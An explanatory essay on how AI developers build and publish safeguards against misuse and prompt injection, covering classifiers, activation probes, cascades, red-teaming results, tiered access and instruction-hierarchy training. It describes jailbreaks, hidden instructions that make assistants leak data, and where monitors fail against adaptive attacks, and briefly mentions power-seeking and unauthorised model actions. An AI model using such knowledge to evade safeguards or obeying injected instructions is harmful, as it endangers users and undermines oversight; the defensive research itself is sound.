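# Publishing defences against AI misuse and adversarial inputs so that other developers can copy them

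## What are these defences, and who thinks they should be published?

A safeguard is any measure that stops or detects harmful use of a deployed AI model. Frontier developers are companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They build safeguards mainly against misuse, where a person uses a model to cause harm, for example to build a weapon or break into a computer system. They also defend their models against hostile text that outsiders plant where a model will read it while working for an honest user. Most of these defences run at inference time, when a trained model is answering requests, though some depend on how the developer trained the model. Some developers publish how their defences work. People in AI safety disagree about whether they should publish more so that other developers can copy what works.

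### The path of a request

A medical student and a poisoner could ask a chat service, in identical words, how a certain toxin damages nerve cells.

Before the model reads anything, the service can verify its users' identities and open some functions only to those it has verified. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body to which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft belong, gives the example of a verified medical researcher who gets a model with fewer restrictions on discussing pathogens. Everyone else gets the standard version, and their questions go through a classifier, a separate model that scores an input or output as harmful or harmless. If the score passes a threshold the developer has chosen, the service blocks the question. A developer can set up a classifier quickly by giving a general language model a short instruction to judge the text. Training a model specially for the job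 takes longer but usually makes each check cheaper and faster.

Most questions pass, and the model starts to answer. Part of the defence is in the model itself. During training, the developer showed it examples of requests to decline and rewarded the answers that human raters or another AI system preferred, so it tends to refuse dangerous requests without outside help. *Preventing AI Misuse*, Ben Clifford's overview for policymakers, also lists the system prompt, a set of instructions that the developer loads before the conversation and usually hides from the user. A probe is a small classifier that reads the model's activations (the intermediate numbers it calculates between question and answer) instead of the text. It adds very little computation or delay, and the Forum thinks it may catch trouble even when the question and the answer both look benign.

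A separate classifier can then check the answer as the model writes it and stop the model partway. If the model is an agent, able to run code or operate other software, the developer can also confine it to a sandbox (an isolated environment with limited network access) or require a person's approval before it runs anything.

A developer can also look at an account's history. Forty questions about toxins in a week, half of them blocked, are better evidence of intent than any single question. Clifford says the developer can flag the user as high-risk, then send a warning, reduce access for a while or ban the account. Human reviewers may look at flagged material, though this is slow and intrudes on privacy. In severe cases the developer may go to the police. Stored logs also let the developer search afterwards for patterns that the live filters missed.

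Real systems follow this layout fairly closely. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes layered safeguards for GPT-6 Astra, the first model the company has placed at its "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability: refusals trained into the model, classifiers around it, and offline detection of abuse, with efforts to disrupt it. For an earlier model, GPT-5.6, OpenAI had added "activation classifiers", which are probes or something close to them.

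Developers layer safeguards because each one lets some attacks through, an approach usually called defence-in-depth. The November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* compares the layers to slices of Swiss cheese, where one slice covers the holes in the next. This only works if the safeguards have different weaknesses. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), a paper from Anthropic, gives some evidence that they can. It found that the errors of a probe and a separate classifier were more independent of each other than the errors of two separate classifiers.

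### How they fail

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards are meant to prevent. Refusal training alone is quite easy to get around. The Forum acknowledges that a model which declines a direct request may still comply when the same request is reworded, broken into steps or set in a different context. Clifford recalls that users jailbroke GPT-4 within 24 hours of its release, after OpenAI had spent six months on safety measures.

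The best systems have improved a lot since 2023. For *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research organisation FAR.AI tested leading companies' flagship models against a large set of common jailbreaks, alone and in combination. It judged the strongest safeguards "still imperfect" but much more robust than their predecessors, and attributed the improvement to more than a year of work on layered defences. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, however, finds that attackers still succeed at a high rate and that progress on worst-case robustness has been slow. The two judgements are compatible because FAR.AI was describing the most robust systems it tested, while the report covers the whole field.

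A universal jailbreak works on most harmful requests in a domain. It worries developers more than an ordinary jailbreak because a serious harmful project needs answers to many questions, and an attacker who must find a new jailbreak for each one will probably give up or get banned. Anthropic built the system in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) specifically to defend against universal jailbreaks. Under the paper's grading instructions, an answer that got past the filter counted as materially answering the question only if it covered a minimum number of topics on a prepared list.

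Adversarial robustness is how well a system keeps behaving as intended when someone chooses inputs to make it fail. It covers both jailbreaks, where the user is the attacker, and prompt injection, where someone places instructions in a web page, file or message so that a model reading it obeys them instead of its user. Prompt injection can harm the user. For example, it could make a paying customer's assistant forward private mail to a stranger.

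The essay *AI safety is not a model property* treats prompt injection as a different problem from misuse. It is pessimistic about solving misuse inside the model because a model, like a computer, lacks the context to tell good uses from bad ones. This seems right about the toxin question, which a student and a poisoner could ask in the same words. It is a weaker objection to safeguards that use an account's history or a user's verified identity, which supply some of the missing context. *A Red Teaming Roadmap Towards System-Level Safety* (2025) makes the related argument that red-teaming, which tests a system by having people or programs try to make it fail, should prioritize the whole product over the model alone.

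Safeguards also produce false positives, which are harmless requests that they block or flag, such as the medical student's. Developers can nearly always catch more misuse by accepting more false positives, so a claim about how much a defence blocks means little without the rate at which it blocks ordinary users. *Constitutional Classifiers++* compared probes and classifiers with every system set to refuse 0.1% of the exchanges in WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. At that rate, a service with ten million exchanges a day would refuse about ten thousand of them, most presumably innocent. False positives can be more disruptive for agents, because a wrong flag can halt hours of work. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards might slow, pause or stop legitimate tasks, including some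 unrelated to cybersecurity.

Nearly all the defences above require the developer to control each step between a user's question and the answer. The developer of an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download and run, does not have that control. Clifford notes that a user can often switch off filters by changing a few lines of code, and that researchers in one study undid the safety training of several Llama models, Meta's open-weight family, for under $200. But an honest company that builds a chat service on an open-weight model controls that service, so it can put classifiers around the model and monitor accounts as OpenAI does, if it knows how.

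### Why companies build them anyway

AI companies need these defences to sell and run their products, so they would do some of this work even if nobody there cared about catastrophic risk. In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) considered whether each kind of safety research helps a company's reputation, helps it comply with regulation, or makes its models more useful. Robustness research does well on all three. Microsoft's reputation suffered when its Bing chatbot threatened users, and customers in high-stakes fields such as surgery or driving will not buy a system that fails on unusual inputs. They write that robustness work "will be key to further commercializing AI systems".

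Companies have much less commercial incentive to study whether a model's own goals are safe. One example is research on power-seeking, the possibility that an AI system would gather money or influence to achieve its goals. Delaney and colleagues expect most of the danger to come from future systems, so a company earns little credit for working on it now. Regulators would struggle to write rules against power-seeking, since many ways of seeking power are legal. The remedies may also make a model worse at the long, persistent planning that customers want.

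The division is visible in how companies organise themselves. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* lists a Mitigations team at Google DeepMind, which handles work such as account bans, refusal training and jailbreak robustness, separately from the company's teams for interpretability and loss of control. Rich Barton-Cooper's *On closed-door AI safety research* quotes Calvin French-Owen, who recalled in 2025 that he saw more attention at OpenAI to practical risks, such as bio-weapons and prompt injection, than to theoretical ones like power-seeking.

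Still, some of these defences are closer to the product than others. Customers will pay to prevent prompt injections because they are the ones harmed. A filter on weapons questions mostly protects strangers, and the typical customer notices it only when it wrongly blocks something, so the incentive to build it has to come mostly from reputation and regulation. The techniques also overlap with those used to guard against misbehaviour by the model itself. Developers can train probes to detect deception by the model as well as dangerous requests, and Axios reports that OpenAI designed its additional safety work on Astra to prevent both malicious use and unauthorised actions by the model.

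### Why a defence can move between companies

Chat services are built alike. They take in text, return text and link each user to an account, and their operators want to prevent much the same things, such as help with weapons or hacking. A classifier that reads only text can run on any model's output, though it may be less accurate if the model's phrasing is unfamiliar. Meta's Llama Guard and Google's ShieldGemma are ready-made classifiers of this kind, and adopters can change Llama Guard's categories of harm. The Forum suggests that both classifiers and user monitoring may be relevant to "downstream developers", companies that configure AI systems for their own use.

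Other layers are harder to reuse. A probe reads the activations of one particular model, so another developer has to train its own. Even the original developer generally has to retrain the probe for each new version of the model, though this is often quick. Refusal training changes the model's parameters, so a second company can reuse the method and perhaps the examples but must do the training again. Developers also need to reset thresholds to suit their users, because a service for toxicologists and a homework helper for children should not block the same questions.

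### The proposal to publish

On the website AI Lab Watch, Zach Stein-Perlman scored AI companies on safety. He wrote there that companies should research how to prevent extreme risks from AI and then "publish it to boost safety at other AI companies". He also wanted them to help outside researchers with mentoring and deep access to models. In *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, he said he saw the scorecard mostly as a collection of information. He stopped maintaining the site in September 2025.

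The recommendation concerns safety research in general and does not mention jailbreak defences. AI Lab Watch's July 2025 scorecard listed it under "Boosting safety research", a category with 14% of the total weight. "Misuse prevention" was a separate category with 12%. Its summary called for companies to prepare to prevent catastrophic misuse of models they serve through their own interfaces, but did not mention publishing their methods. Applying the recommendation to safeguards therefore extends it, though in a natural way.

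In an October 2024 post, *What AI companies should do*, Stein-Perlman argued that companies should share safety research "as a public good", because this makes powerful AI safer even if another company develops it. In *List of AI safety papers from companies 2023 2024*, he wrote that publishing good safety research has a positive externality, meaning that it benefits people other than the publisher. He hoped that tracking their papers would give companies more reason to publish.

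Supporters of publication, including Barton-Cooper and *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025), claim that knowledge of safeguards spreads too slowly when each company keeps its own private. As a result, they say, other companies repeat work already done elsewhere and release models that are less safe than they could have been. Critics claim that a published defence shows attackers what they have to beat, a risk that Delaney and colleagues raise about robustness research in particular. Critics also say that publication gives competitors commercially valuable information for free.

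Stein-Perlman conceded part of the critics' point in a footnote to his October 2024 post, where he wrote that some safety practices, such as adversarial robustness, work better when outsiders do not know the details. He added that in some cases a company can share with other labs and get most of the benefit with few of the drawbacks. He still thought lots of safety research was good to publish, but it is not clear that he wanted every detail of a jailbreak defence made public.

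## How do published defences against jailbreaks and dangerous requests work?

Anthropic has published two papers on Constitutional Classifiers, the filters it built to stop its Claude models from helping people make weapons. Together they cover the defence from the written rules it is based on to the computation needed to run it on real traffic. Google DeepMind has published similar work on probes for Google's Gemini models. The papers do not include everything a developer would need to copy these defences. Anthropic left certain details out of *Constitutional Classifiers* "to preserve system security".

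### From written rules to a filter

The constitution is a list, in plain English, of what the filter should block and what it should allow. Anthropic published one for chemical weapons. The forbidden part covers the most tightly controlled substances under the Chemical Weapons Convention and names the stages of a weapons project, from acquiring chemicals to delivering them. The permitted part is far longer and includes the chemistry of baking, common medicines and laboratory safety. It also includes counterfeiting money and planning an assassination. Anthropic presumably doesn't want Claude to help with those either, but this filter is meant to block only chemical weapons requests, and a filter with a narrow purpose is probably easier to train.

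The permitted list also makes the filter more secure. If a classifier flags homework as weapons work, the developer has to raise the blocking threshold to avoid refusing students, and then more attacks get through. Anthropic found that robustness dropped when it trained the classifier without a permitted list.

Anthropic then gave the rules to a helpful-only model, a version of Claude that it had never trained to refuse requests. This model wrote training examples, consisting of questions in each category and answers to them, and another model removed accidental refusals. To make the filter harder to confuse, the team translated and paraphrased the examples, combined them with known jailbreak techniques, and had a model invent new attacks. It also added harmless exchanges collected from contractors instead of customers. Since models write most of the examples, Anthropic can change what the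 filter blocks by editing the rules and running the process again.

The 2025 system used two classifiers, which were language models that Anthropic trained further on these examples. The input classifier read the request. The output classifier read the answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time as the model wrote it, because users expect text to appear immediately. This made training awkward because each example had one label for the whole answer, but the classifier had to judge unfinished answers.

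Suppose an answer has $T$ tokens and a label $y$, which is 1 if the answer is harmful and 0 if it is harmless. After each token $T'$, the classifier estimates the probability that the full answer will prove harmful, $p(y=1 \mid t_{1:T'})$. Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda \, \mathcal{L}_{\text{NTP}} + \sum_{T'=1}^{T} \mathcal{L}_{\text{BCE}}\big(y,\; p(y=1 \mid t_{1:T'})\big)$$

The sum adds a penalty for each token (binary cross-entropy) that grows as the estimate moves away from the correct label. The first term is the usual penalty for predicting the next token badly. Anthropic kept this term, with weight $\lambda$, as regularisation, to discourage the model from fitting its training examples too closely.

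At the start of training, Anthropic counted each token's estimate separately. Over the first three-quarters of training, it gradually replaced each token's estimate with the highest estimate so far in the answer. In use, only the highest estimate matters, because the service stops the answer once a score crosses the threshold. Training on the maximum from the beginning would have been less stable, since the classifier would have learned only from the highest-scoring token.

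A user might still read something dangerous before the filter stops the answer. Anthropic tested this on about 10,000 automated jailbreak attempts and judged that the filter had acted too late in 117 of them.

### Two systems behind one set of figures

In the summary of the 2025 paper, the figures of more than 3,000 hours of red-teaming and a 0.38% increase in refusals apply to different systems.

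Human red-teamers attacked only a prototype. Anthropic recruited them through HackerOne, a company that runs programmes paying outsiders to find flaws (bug bounties). It invited 405 people, estimates that 183 took an active part, and offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that worked on ten dangerous questions. Language models graded each answer against what a model without safeguards would have written. Participants filed 113 reports over an estimated 4,720 hours (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417). None got all ten questions answered in even half the detail of the unguarded model's answers, though nine got more than six answered to that standard. One report looked like a universal jailbreak at first, but Anthropic traced it to a fault in how it had deployed the classifier.

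The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, which Anthropic admitted was impractical.

Anthropic then built a second version with smaller classifiers, a much longer permitted list and new thresholds. It raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points on a sample of 5,000 real conversations, and increased the compute needed to run the model by 23.7%. It refused over 95% of a large set of automated jailbreak attempts, while the same model without classifiers refused 14%. However, no human red-teamers attacked this version, and its constitution covered only chemical weapons. When Anthropic applied the improved method to the prototype's broader constitution, which also covers biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the resulting system wrongly refused about 1.74% of traffic.

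The 2025 evidence shows that a very strict filter can withstand determined people and that a practical one can withstand scripted attacks, but it doesn't show that any single filter can do both.

The paper is more convincing on how much classifiers add to refusal training. Anthropic ran a random tenth of the prompts from the bounty programme against different combinations of safeguards. The helpful-only model gave harmful answers to about 16% of them, a low figure because many participants had changed the meaning of the questions. Refusal training brought this down only to 14%. An input classifier brought it to 2%, and adding the output classifier brought it to 0.5%.

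Anthropic also tried to estimate how much partial success helps an attacker. Suppose a hypothetical weapons project has 50 steps, all of which must work. An attacker using an unguarded model has a 95% chance of succeeding at each step. With the classifiers in place, an attacker as skilled as the bounty's most successful participant gets full detail 60% of the time and half the detail otherwise. Half the detail gives only a 50% chance of success, so the average chance per step falls from 95% to 77%. The chance of completing all 50 steps falls from about 8% to about two in a million. In Anthropic's own simulation, the median reduction was about 100,000-fold.

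These figures are too optimistic to use as a forecast because the calculation allows only one try at each step, and Anthropic acknowledged that a person could often recover from a mistake by asking again. The calculation still explains why a developer would put so much effort into stopping universal jailbreaks and tolerate some leaks.

### What the 2026 version changed

Further testing found weaknesses in classifiers that judged the request and the answer separately. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Anthropic replaced them with an "exchange classifier", which reads the answer together with the request that produced it. Red-teamers found 13 high-risk vulnerabilities in 695,000 attempts against the older design and two in 226,000 against the exchange classifier, which is about half the rate. Anthropic counted a vulnerability as high-risk if it got more than five of eight target questions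 answered at half the detail of an unguarded model. The exchange classifier cost 50% more to run because a larger model had to read every answer.

To reduce the compute needed, Anthropic arranged the checks in a cascade. A classifier that uses little compute checks every exchange and passes only suspicious ones to a classifier that uses more. Suppose the first check adds 1% to the compute for all traffic, and the second adds 25% to the compute for the 5% that the first check flags. The total is 1 + 0.05 × 25 = 2.25%, compared with 25% if the second check ran on everything. The first check can produce many false positives, since a flag leads only to a closer look, but any attack it misses never reaches the second check. Anthropic therefore set the first threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of its known attacks.

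In Anthropic's first cascade, the first-stage classifier used about a third as much compute as the second-stage one and passed on roughly 10% of traffic. Together with other optimisations, the cascade cut the exchange classifier's compute use by a factor of 5.4, with about the same rate of serious vulnerabilities. No participant in the bounty programme found a universal jailbreak, but expert red-teamers outside it did, with substantial effort and automated tools. The abstract of *Constitutional Classifiers++* at ICLR, a machine learning conference, describes this intermediate version, so the 0.036% refusal rate it gives is not the final system's.

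About 77% of the remaining cost came from the cheap classifier, because it had to read everything. Anthropic's last change was to replace it with a probe. A language model processes text in a stack of layers, each of which produces its own activations. Anthropic's probe takes the activations from every layer at each token, multiplies each number by a learned weight, and adds them up to get a score. In symbols, the probability of harm at token $t$ is

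$$p_t = \sigma(W^\top \psi_t + b)$$

where $\psi_t$ is the list of activations, $W$ the weights, $b$ a constant, and $\sigma$ a function that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The probe is cheap because the model has already calculated the activations. Anthropic worked out the cost for Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight Google model. A probe on it would need about 377,000 operations per token, while even a small separate classifier, with 4 billion parameters, would need about 8 billion.

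Two training techniques made the probe good enough to use. Anthropic averaged its scores over 16 tokens at a time, so that one odd word could not trigger it, and gave most weight in training to the places where its scores for harm were highest. Without this weighting, the probe would learn to give high scores to any harmless opening that sometimes leads to a harmful answer. On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming, the finished probe did almost as well as a separate classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5, though it flagged more harmless scientific questions.

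In the final system, the probe scores all traffic and passes about 5.5% of it to a separate classifier. For those exchanges, the system adds 0.55 times the probe's score to 0.45 times the classifier's, because the two tend to make different mistakes.

| | 2025 prototype | 2025 practical version | 2026 production system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human red-teaming | about 4,720 hours (estimate) | none | about 1,736 hours (estimate) |
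| Universal jailbreaks found by red-teamers | none | not applicable | none |
| Partial bypasses | nine reports with more than six of ten questions answered at half detail | under 5% of automated attempts succeeded | one attack with more than five of eight questions answered at half detail |
| Refusals on real traffic | about 44% | 0.38 percentage points added | 0.05% |
| Added compute | higher than the practical version | 23.7% | about 1% |

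Anthropic estimated the 1% figure for Claude Opus 4 traffic in a January 2026 post about the new system. It roughly agrees with the paper, in which the production system needs 3.5% of the compute the older classifiers needed. Anthropic also says in the post that a bug bounty on the first generation found one universal jailbreak, although the 2025 paper reports none. The post may refer to a later test.

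How much refusals fell depends on which measurement of the older design is used. Anthropic advertised an 87% drop, from 0.38% of traffic to 0.05%. But when it measured the older design again for the 2026 paper, it found a refusal rate of 0.073%, which makes the drop about a third. Both intermediate versions refused slightly less traffic than the final one.

The robustness figures are also weak evidence about which version is more robust. Red-teamers found one serious vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts, the lowest rate Anthropic has measured, but at the previous version's rate they would have found only about 1.7. The saving in compute is much clearer. The production system uses about an eighth as much as the first cascade, and nothing in the tests suggests that it is weaker.

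### Probes for Gemini

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) described their work at Google DeepMind as a case study for other developers who want to use probes against misuse. They wanted to catch requests for help with cyberattacks, which are hard to filter because they often look much like requests for help with defence, and both resemble ordinary programming.

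Their probes read only the input, using one layer from the middle of Gemini 2.5 Flash. Long inputs were the main problem. Gemini accepts up to about a million tokens, so a user can paste in several collections of source code along with a one-line request. A simple probe averages its scores over the whole input, so one harmful line barely changes the average. In their tests, such a probe missed 99% of the attacks in long inputs. Training on long inputs solved the problem but cost 22 times as much.

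They looked for a design that could learn from short inputs and still work on long ones. The probe they selected slides a window of ten tokens along the input, takes a weighted average inside each window, and uses the highest result:

$$\text{score} = \max_t \; \frac{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} \alpha_j v_j}{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} \alpha_j}$$

Here $v_j$ is the evidence of harm at token $j$ and $\alpha_j$ is the weight given to that token. The probe calculates both from the activations. The real probe does this ten times in parallel, with different learned parameters. The probe missed 3% of attacks in long inputs and wrongly flagged 1.2% of long, ordinary programming requests. The team also searched through about 2,500 designs using AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program to improve its score. The best of these did about as well as the team's own design.

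To compare classifiers, Kramár and colleagues used a weighted average of their errors. Relative to a missed attack, a false positive counted ten times as much on ordinary traffic and less than half as much on a harmless cybersecurity question. The selected probe had an error of 2.64%, compared with 2.04% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to judge the request, and 2.21% for the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro. Only the smallest of the three language models did worse than the selected probe, although the researchers claim in the caption to the paper's opening figure to outperform language models at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. The full results do support the claim about cost.

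The best results came from a cascade that sent the input to Gemini 2.5 Flash when the probe's result was uncertain, about 8% of the time. The cascade had a lower error than either model alone, although the error bars are wide.

The probe did much worse against inputs designed to deceive it. It missed 42% of attacks that another model had disguised and 26% of attacks that developed gradually over a conversation. Kramár and colleagues wrote that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence.

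Unlike Google's probe, Anthropic's reads every layer of the model, and Anthropic found that performance fell steadily as the probe used fewer. Kramár and colleagues did not test a probe on all layers, which they named as a limitation. Anthropic's probe also follows the answer as the model writes it, so it can catch a harmless-looking request that leads to a dangerous reply. However, Anthropic cut its test conversations off at 20,000 tokens when it analysed its probes, while the long inputs at Google averaged more than 900,000. Kramár and colleagues suggested that the two approaches could be combined, and another developer would probably want to try a probe that reads every layer with Google's sliding window.

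We can't say which company's defence is better, because they ran different tests. Anthropic paid people to try to get detailed answers about weapons from a complete system. Google measured how often a probe misjudged prepared sets of requests about hacking, and did not test whether an attacker could complete a whole project. Google's 42% miss rate therefore can't be compared with Anthropic's single serious vulnerability in 198,000 attempts. The subjects also differ in difficulty, because few ordinary conversations come close to discussing how to make nerve agents, while many programmers ask about security flaws every day.

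Anthropic and Google both settled on a first check that takes little compute, followed by a second that takes more. *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports that OpenAI did too, though its first check only looks for a sensitive topic such as biology, and the second decides whether the exchange is harmful. The companies drew partly on each other's work. For one of their baselines, Google's researchers used a probe design that Anthropic had published in 2025.

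### Repairing a filter after an attack

Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, assumed that attackers will always find some jailbreaks. They proposed that developers watch for new ones and block each kind soon after it appears.

The researchers took a successful attack and had a language model write up to 1,000 variants in the same style with different harmful goals. They then trained an input classifier on the variants, along with ordinary requests so that it would not start refusing everything. They tested this on six kinds of attack against three models, using one of Meta's Llama Guard classifiers as the filter. After the defence had seen one example of each kind, the success rate of further attacks of the same kind fell by a factor of more than 240. For altered versions of the attacks, it fell by a factor of more than 15. The second figure is the better guide to real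 use, since attackers change methods that stop working. Refusals of ordinary requests rose very little.

Across both sets of attacks, 12% of attempts succeeded after training on the one original example, but only about 1.3% did after training on 1,000 variants. Peng and colleagues also tested simpler methods, such as having a language model write text patterns to block. These worked well on the attacks used to develop them but much less well on altered versions.

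A developer can only respond to attacks that it notices. The experiment assumed that the developer could recognise a jailbreak afterwards, for example by running a slow check on answers it had already sent. The developer also has to respond before much harm is done, and how long it has depends on what the attacker wants. A repair on the second day may be enough if the attacker's project takes weeks of questions, but it comes too late if one answer is enough to cause a disaster. Peng and colleagues added that someone who knew how the response worked might be able to design attacks around it.

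Peng and colleagues first proposed rapid response as an alternative to strong filters, but Anthropic has since treated it as a supplement to them. *Constitutional Classifiers*, which shares three authors with the earlier paper, lists it among the defences that should accompany classifiers. Anthropic also used a similar process during development, generating new training data whenever it noticed a weakness. The 2026 redesign followed the same process more slowly. Anthropic found attacks that worked on its deployed approach, and about a year after *Constitutional Classifiers* it published a system that resisted them better.

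### From single requests to accounts

Even an accurate filter produces mostly false alarms when misuse is rare. Suppose a service handles 100 million requests, of which 100 are harmful. Its filter catches 95% of harmful requests and wrongly flags 0.05% of harmless ones, which is about as good as the best published figures. The filter then flags 95 harmful requests and about 50,000 harmless ones, so only about one flag in 527 is correct.

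Whether this matters depends on what the developer does with a flag. If the service only declines to answer, it annoys 50,000 people and blocks 95 dangerous requests, which seems a reasonable trade. But if it banned every account it flagged, more than 99.8% of the bans would be mistakes. Human review would find the real cases, but at two minutes per flag it would take about 1,670 hours. For half the flags to be correct, the filter could wrongly flag only about one harmless request in a million.

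Account-level monitoring makes the same filter more useful by looking for accounts that it flags repeatedly. If false positives fell at random, a user who sent 100 harmless requests would have about a 5% chance of getting one flag, but only about a one in 50,000 chance of getting three or more. Someone who kept asking for help with a weapon would reach three flags almost immediately. The developer could then simply refuse a request that raises a single flag, and investigate only the accounts that collect several.

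False positives most often affect people whose legitimate work involves dangerous subjects. A toxicologist, or a penetration tester who breaks into systems with the owner's permission, may set off the filter every day and be refused answers they need for their work. Their account history would make them look more suspicious than any single request does. According to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026), many people who defend computer systems were getting high refusal rates from frontier models.

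Tiered access, which relaxes safeguards for verified users, is meant to fix this. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) announced a pilot in February, alongside GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI aimed to strengthen safeguards for all users while still letting defenders use the model's new abilities to find and fix flaws.

By the time of GPT-5.5, OpenAI had three levels of access. Ordinary users got standard safeguards. Users with trusted access got "more precise safeguards" for work such as analysing malware or checking that a repair works. The most permissive level was a separate model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, offered as a preview for specialised, authorised work, with stronger verification and account-level controls. Given the arithmetic above, a developer that removes some of the checks on individual requests needs to know more about who is sending them.

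In August, OpenAI reorganised the upper levels as part of Daybreak, its programme for cybersecurity defenders. Axios reported that the lower tier, Daybreak Blue, offered GPT-5.6 Sol without its system-level cyber guardrails. The higher tier, Daybreak Red, offered GPT-5.6-Cyber for more advanced research, including confirming that a flaw can be exploited. OpenAI describes the Blue change as "reduced refusals" for verified defensive work, so Blue users will probably still get some refusals.

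The access a tier gives depends on the model. In OpenAI's table of access levels, Blue users get reduced refusals on GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and two of the GPT-6 models. For the more capable GPT-6 Astra, and for most uses of GPT-6.1, they get the same safeguards as the public unless they work inside an organisation with Red approval. GPT-6 Cyber needs separate approval even at the Red level. OpenAI therefore requires more trust as its models become more dangerous, and a user who qualified for one model may have to qualify again for the next.

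Verification can confirm that someone works for a security company, but not how that person will use the model. It also makes the account worth stealing, because whoever controls it gets a model with fewer safeguards. This is presumably why OpenAI checks login security as well as identity. Organisations with trusted access can meet the login requirement by attesting that their single sign-on uses phishing-resistant authentication.

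## How do published defences against hidden instructions work?

Suppose a user asks an email assistant to read her latest message, in which Bob suggests meeting at ten o'clock. Below that, Bob has added a line telling the assistant to forward him every email in her inbox. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) uses much the same example to explain prompt injection. The attack works because a language model receives the user's request and Bob's email as one run of text, and it does not reliably separate instructions from material it should only read.

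Hidden instructions target the user, who in a jailbreak would be the attacker. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) point out in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* that a user has nothing to gain by attacking an assistant that already has all her permissions. The developer, the user and any business that bought the assistant all want the attack to fail.

The safeguards described so far don't help much against this attack. Forwarding email is an ordinary request, so a classifier for dangerous content has nothing to detect, and training a model to refuse harmful requests doesn't teach it to refuse this one. Banning the account would punish the user, who is the victim of the attack.

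### Training the model

In 2024, OpenAI published a defence that ranks the sources of text a model reads. Instructions from the application's developer come first, then the user's, then anything that a tool returns, such as a web page or an email. The model should follow a lower-ranked instruction only if it fits with the higher-ranked ones. For example, a car dealer's chatbot should speak Spanish if a user tells it to, but it shouldn't agree to sell him a car for a dollar.

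Wallace and colleagues taught GPT-3.5 Turbo this ranking with synthetic examples. For compatible instructions, they split a request such as "write a 20 line poem in spanish" into pieces, placed the pieces at different ranks, and trained the model to produce the same poem. For conflicting instructions, they mostly trained the model to give the answer it would have given if it had never seen the lower-ranked instruction. They treated every instruction on a web page as conflicting. To write injections, they trained another model by rewarding it for confusing the first model.

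The model trained on these examples improved most, by 63%, at resisting attempts to extract the developer's hidden instructions, compared with a similar model that had not seen them. It also resisted attacks left out of its training, including injections through tools other than the web browser. But it became worse at answering harmless questions about its own instructions and harmless requests worded like jailbreaks.

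OpenAI followed this work with a training dataset, described in *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) and meant to avoid rewarding models that look robust only because they refuse too much. According to *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026), the dataset uses tasks whose answers a program can check, and new attacks are added during training. GPT-5-Mini's average robustness across 16 benchmarks rose from 84.1% to 94.1%, with very little loss of general ability. The model also reached the ceiling of an internal OpenAI test of prompt injection in agents, but that test used fixed attacks.

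Google DeepMind's experience with Gemini shows how misleading it can be to test a defence only against fixed attacks. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how the team trained Gemini 2.5 on simulated attacks, a method known as adversarial training. The team generated varied conversations containing invented private information, in which Gemini used tools such as email. Automated attackers then wrote thousands of hidden instructions that successfully extracted this information. To get correct replies to these attacks, the team added a warning to the prompt and kept only replies in which Gemini did what the user had asked. They trained the model on these replies and also used reinforcement learning.

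In the main test, the user asks Gemini to summarise an email or a calendar event, and the attack succeeds only if Gemini calls a function that sends out the user's passport number. On a separate, wider set of 1,799 prompts, attacks developed against Gemini 2.0 succeeded 92% of the time against that model and 18% of the time against Gemini 2.5. But when the attackers could develop new attacks against Gemini 2.5, the best method still succeeded 53.6% of the time through email, down from 99.8%. Through the calendar, which the team had left out of training, it succeeded 94.6% of the time, down from 100%.

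Shi and colleagues report an average reduction of about 47 percentage points (given as 47%) across three attack methods and two tools. Averaging across methods makes the defence look stronger than it was, since a real attacker would choose the method that works best.

The team also tried ending the prompt with a warning not to disclose private information. Against the best attack method, this brought the calendar figure down to 6.2%. The same warning on Gemini 2.0, without the training, gave 10.8%, so the warning accounted for most of the protection in this test. However, it would hinder a user who wanted to send her passport number to a travel agent, and Shi and colleagues suspect that it would work less well against more complex attacks.

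Google noticed no loss of general ability from the training. Gemini 2.5 Flash matched other top models on a public leaderboard at launch, though that doesn't show how it would have scored without the training.

SecAlign, a method from researchers at Meta and the University of California, Berkeley, needs no collection of real attacks. It starts with ordinary tasks, each consisting of an instruction and some data, and inserts the instruction from one task into the data of another. For example, the user asks for a recipe for a named dish, and the data is the word "omelette" followed by a question about the origins of yoga. Training makes the model prefer the recipe to an answer about yoga. The method compares the model in training with a frozen copy of the original. For an answer $y$ to the combined input $x$, it calculates

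$$r(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that the model in training gives the answer and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the probability that the frozen copy does. Training then minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,r(y_w) - r(y_l)\,]\big)$$

Here $y_w$ is the recipe, $y_l$ the answer about yoga, $\beta$ a constant, and $\sigma$ the same function as in Anthropic's probe. The loss falls as the model becomes more likely to produce the recipe rather than the yoga answer, compared with the original model. This comparison helps limit other changes to the model.

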